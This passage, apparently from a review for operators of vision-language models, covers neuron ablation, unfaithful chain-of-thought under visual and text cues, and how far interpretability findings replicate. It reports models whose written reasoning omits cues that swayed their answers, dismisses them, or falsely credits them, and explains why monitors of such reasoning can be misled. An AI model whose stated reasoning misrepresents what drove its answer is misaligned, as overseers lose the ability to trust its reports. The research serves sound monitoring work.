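Removing 17 to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, by contrast, left the text fluent, but the captions no longer matched the picture. Lu and colleagues call the language model the main vulnerability. For an operator, though, fluent descriptions of the wrong thing may be more dangerous than gibberish, which is easy to notice without a monitor.

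The model cannot produce text without the four neurons, so a large effect from ablation does not reveal what a component does. A small effect can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing component. Even a well-chosen edit can have unwanted effects. For instance, removing the heads that draw on stored knowledge would make a model more likely to report the colour in the picture when the user wants the usual one. Operators need to test any such edit on ordinary text and on questions they did not intend it to affect.

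### What written explanations leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so operators can monitor it without access to activations. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that this reasoning rarely mentions subtle biasing cues in images, but mentions explicit cues in text more often. Because the image cues were subtle and the text cues explicit, subtlety could explain part of the difference.

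Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested four open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on questions about the colours of shapes or recoloured objects. They added cues pointing to a wrong option, either as marks in the picture or as a hint in the text. They used only questions that the model answered correctly without a cue.

When given both the text hint and the marks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong colour they indicated for 49 of 50 shapes. Its explanations mentioned the text hint in 40 of these cases and the marks in only eight. The model may not have recognised the marks as a suggestion, but the researchers did not test this. With marks alone, the four models' explanations mentioned the marks in a total of 45 of 98 errors on shapes, but in only one of 39 errors on recoloured photographs.

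Models could mention a cue and still be misled by it. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added the text hint to the marks, Qwen2.5-VL's errors on shapes rose from 44 to 49, while the errors that mentioned no cue fell from 40 to six. Asking models to state their evidence and any cues before answering increased errors in seven of 12 comparisons and reduced them in three. A monitor that treats mention of a cue as evidence that the model resisted it would be wrong in many of these cases.

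Larger commercial models have similar problems. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 a programming task with two equally valid solutions, together with a picture of a simple symbol. Claude and GPT-5.4 never chose the recursive solution (in which a function calls itself) without a picture, but always chose it when shown a red heart. Random noise and ordinary photographs had little or no effect.

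When a symbol shifted Gemini's rate of choosing recursion by at least 10 percentage points, the symbol was dismissed as irrelevant in 71.5% of the model's reasoning texts. This figure probably overstates the problem. Gemini chose recursion 40% of the time without a picture, and with only 20 answers per symbol, about half of all symbols would pass the 10-point threshold by chance. Even a symbol that raises the rate from 40% to 60% leaves most answers unchanged, so many of the dismissals may have been accurate. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake. When a symbol had no effect, 74.7% of the model's reasoning texts described the symbol as having determined the choice.

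### How far the findings carry over

Tartaglini and colleagues could test these models only from outside. Nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and few of the findings have had the same amount of testing:

| Finding | Models examined | Extent of replication |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens resemble words in context | 15 open models | Several families, but weaker in two models with 32 and 34 billion parameters |
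| Spatial relations reach the answer through the query tokens | Qwen3-VL 4B, 8B and 32B, InternVL3.5-4B | Two families and three sizes |
| A small set of heads is necessary for answers from stored knowledge | Five models, 3 to 10 billion parameters | Three families |
| Image and text circuits overlap little | Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B, Gemma-3-12B | Three families, one size of each |
| Editing visual tokens removes hallucinated objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B | Two models in detail |
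| Logit-lens training reduces hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two models |
| Circuit traces help to detect hallucinations | Gemma-3-4B | One model |
| Router heads select the source named in the question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One model |
| Steering the final token corrects counts | InternVL2-1B | One model |
| Removing four neurons destroys language ability | LLaVA-1.5-7B | One model, since InstructBLIP needed at least 1,000 |

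Most of the replications are by a single team using one method on several models, so a flaw in the method would affect all of them.

Larger models can fail in similar ways to small ones but for different reasons. GPT-5 has given the textbook answers to altered illusions, which looks like a conflict between the image and stored knowledge, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a few attention heads decide the outcome. Size can also change behaviour. For example, *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that large proprietary models become highly susceptible to suggestions in the question when the visual evidence is weak.

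Most of the internal experiments examine a single word, predicted from the final token of the prompt. But a medical report or a long chain of reasoning contains hundreds of words, and each can depend on the earlier words as well as the image. A monitor that checks only the final prompt token would miss an error that begins later in the answer.

An operator who hosts an open model can repeat the relevant experiment on the exact version it runs, using images and questions from its own users, and should repeat it after every update. Customers of a closed service cannot do this, but they can remove the image, or add and remove a suspected cue while keeping everything else the same, and compare the answers over repeated runs. This shows whether the cue changes the answer, which the model's written explanation often does not.
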